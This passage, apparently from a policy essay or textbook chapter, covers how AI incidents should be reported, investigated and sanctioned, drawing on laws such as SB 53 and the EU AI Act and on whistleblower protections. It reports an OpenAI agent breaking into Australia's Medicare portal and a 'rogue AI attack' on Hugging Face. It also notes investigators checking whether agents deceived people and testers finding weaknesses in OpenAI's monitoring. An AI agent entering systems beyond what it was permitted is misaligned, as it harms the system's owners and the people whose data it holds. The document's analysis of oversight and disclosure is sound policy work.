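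The email called the problem a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and evidence. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already set out how to tell other organisations about flaws in their software. But a company whose agent has broken into another organisation's live system should do more than report a flaw. It should telephone someone in authority there, say plainly that its agent broke in, and hand over the records of what the agent read, copied and changed.

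OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Another nine days passed before his office heard about the flaw, because staff at the government agency checked it first.

On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), though headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggest the duty is settled. The government is also weighing a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown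 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator and "significant penalties". The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. It didn't release the review's findings, so the public can't compare the recommendations with what went wrong.

### Which incidents companies must report

Existing laws on AI incidents would have done little to help the Australians. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers deaths and injuries caused by a loss of control of a model, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably didn't qualify.

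Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. After learning of their model's involvement, they have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day limit might cover an agent's break-in, but the company would report it to the AI Office, not the Australian government. An incident can also fall between these categories, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the German wiki incident did.

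New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* three weeks before the Medicare breach, partly to show how it complied with California's law and the EU code. The framework has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. A company can follow such a procedure and still tell nobody about an incident that doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators could fix this by adding a simpler duty. If a company's agent entered someone else's system without permission, the company would have to tell the owner within days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

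### Letting outsiders investigate

In a proposal of 28 July, METR argued that companies should log incidents systematically and that independent researchers should lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish first which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or cooperated with other agents, and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether training had rewarded similar behaviour, and ask whether the company's proposed fix would remove it.

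Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and suggested publishing the basic facts sooner.

OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment of the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research carried it out in six days on site. That is long enough to check the company's account against its transcripts, but probably not to trace a behaviour through months of training. On 26 August OpenAI and two independent organisations published technical reports on the incident. The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also referred to "what OpenAI still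 hasn't disclosed".

Unlike METR, the US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records when it investigates an air crash, and it decides for itself when it has finished. Congress has begun asking questions about AI agents, and METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, as recorded in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

### Reporting a flaw in someone else's model

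Outsiders often find a flaw before it causes an incident. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities discovered that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published their findings 90 days later, a customary waiting period in computer security.

A good report gives the model version, the date, what the model did and how often, and who could be harmed. The reporter should give the developer enough detail to reproduce the problem, and withhold that detail from everyone else until the developer has had time to respond. Many companies take reports through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for example, one developer states that it permits and encourages good-faith testing through such a programme.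 Bounties work less well for flaws they exclude, and a programme for ordinary software bugs might exclude dangerous advice from a model.

A developer that receives a report of a flaw should confirm receipt within a few days, name someone to handle it, and say what it plans to do. It should not threaten the finder or close their account for honest testing. If it decides not to fix the flaw, it should explain why and let the finder publish. It should also warn other developers, because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that finders use a standard form and send it to a shared centre, which would pass it to every developer affected.

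AI developers can reasonably ask for more time to fix a flaw than a software maker would need, since retraining a model may reduce the flaw without removing it. But an open-ended delay leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem. A person who agrees on a disclosure date with the developer at the start can cite it if the developer later asks for another month.

### When to go outside the organisation

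Staff face a harder decision than outside testers because they may lose their jobs. If the voice-cloning group's leader wanted to repair the service quietly, without telling the 14 patients, and the clinician disagreed, the clinician could first go to the university's ethics board or research-integrity office, which have power over the project and no reason to protect it. She should go beyond them if they do nothing, or immediately if thieves are calling patients' families while a committee waits for its next meeting.

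In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind. OpenAI had recently faced criticism for exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and had said it would not enforce those terms. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create anonymous channels to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many dangers of AI did not yet involve breaking the law.

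Some newer protections cover more than illegal conduct:

| Law | Who has protection | Which concerns count | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company |
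| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, normally after trying to tell the employer |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and of many other EU laws | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
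| US law on federal grants and contracts | Employees of the organisations that receive the money | A breach of law or a substantial danger to public health or safety, if connected with the grant or contract | Managers, inspectors general, members of Congress and others |

SB 53 is the most specific to AI and one of the narrowest. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Voice cloning and telephone fraud would not meet that test, but if an employee warned the attorney general about them, California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed her employer was breaking the law. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and brief directors every quarter.

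The clinician's best protection might be the law on federal grants, if such a grant pays for the project. In the EU, the whistleblower directive could also protect her if she went to the press, provided the danger was imminent or the authorities had failed to act within the time allowed, normally three months. But the directive covers only reports of breaches of law. The AI Act exempts most pure research, so a report about a dangerous university project might not be protected.

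Contractors have uneven protection. SB 53 covers only employees. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites reports even from people who aren't sure they have seen misconduct. But unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees, it tells contract staff to go first to their own employer, which may fear losing OpenAI as a customer.

Confidentiality agreements remain a risk for anyone who speaks outside the channels these laws protect. California forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and the EU directive doesn't let workers sign away their rights. US trade-secret law also gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law. None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who sends documents about a suspected violation to a journalist or an outside evaluator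 such as METR.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody had broken a law. Employees couldn't waive their rights in a contract. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

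Anyone considering a report should talk to a lawyer before copying documents, because even a protected disclosure can still lead to a dispute about how they got the documents. A written record of what they saw, when, and whom they told also helps. They should share only what the recipient needs. For example, a regulator can act on "the company has known since 12 August and has not told the owner" without seeing the model's training code.

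### What each forum can impose

| Forum | Possible sanctions | A documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board or its regulator | Refuse or suspend research | In 2001 US regulators suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a volunteer died |
| Funder | Stop or recover money, bar applicants | Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle claims over falsified data in federal grants |
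| Employer | Reprimand, dismiss, sue | ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of a model |
| Conference | Reject, ban | NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 |
| Journal | Correct, retract | A paper on public social-media posts ended in retraction after complaints about its ethics |
| Professional society | Admonish, expel | ACM keeps most outcomes confidential |
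| Data-protection authority | Fine, order deletion | The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Order a company to delete models | Everalbum, a photo app, had to delete models trained on users' pictures in 2021 |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Restrict a model, fine its provider | The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026 |
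| Affected community | Exclude people, refuse their work | Linux maintainers stopped accepting the University of Minnesota's patches |

An order to delete a model may cost a company more than a fine if it has spent millions on training. Other sanctions are hard to enforce. Clearview, for example, had no office in the EU and disputed that the Dutch regulator had any power over it.

The researchers in the table's cases were punished for misconduct in the work itself, such as false data, a lack of consent or a harmful experiment. None were punished because strangers misused an honest result. In the voice-cloning case, the group could be penalized for losing patients' files or hiding the theft, but probably not for underestimating how much fraud its model would cause.

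### Whether penalties discourage candour

A company that publishes its failures gives regulators, journalists and plaintiffs material to use against it. Whether a penalty makes the company more honest depends on what the penalty is for and how likely anyone is to discover a failure the company hides.

Suppose a report would cost a company $5 million in lost business, and managers think there is a one in five chance that the truth will come out anyway. Honesty would be cheaper only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $25 million ($5 million ÷ 0.2). The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of discovery to four in five, a penalty just over $6.25 million would be enough. Good protection can therefore partly substitute for a very large fine. This calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which may matter more, and managers could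 easily misjudge the chance of discovery.

Deadlines can create a similar problem. Most start when a company discovers an incident, so they never start for a company that doesn't look through its records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through old runs, and the public criticism that followed could discourage a less careful competitor from searching. Regulators can counter this by requiring companies to monitor their agents and by making inadequate monitoring a separate offence. Australia's proposed offence could help if companies can defend themselves by showing that they took adequate precautions, as they can under British bribery law. Outsiders would need to test those precautions. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks.

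Aviation separates honest mistakes from concealment more clearly. Since the 1970s American pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation, though not for a crime or an accident. This encourages people to report small errors before they lead to crashes. A similar scheme would be harder to set up for AI, because so few companies build the most advanced models that readers could often guess which one had reported. Companies in METR's 2026 assessment shared only two incidents anonymously. Companies also shouldn't be excused for telling victims late, since the Australians needed to know about their portal whatever OpenAI's intentions were.

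The voice-cloning group faces the same choice with its clinics. If it permanently bans the clinic that lost its password, the next clinic to lose one may not report it. The group could instead promise to restore access for any clinic that reports a theft within a day and changes its passwords, and to remove any clinic that hides a theft.
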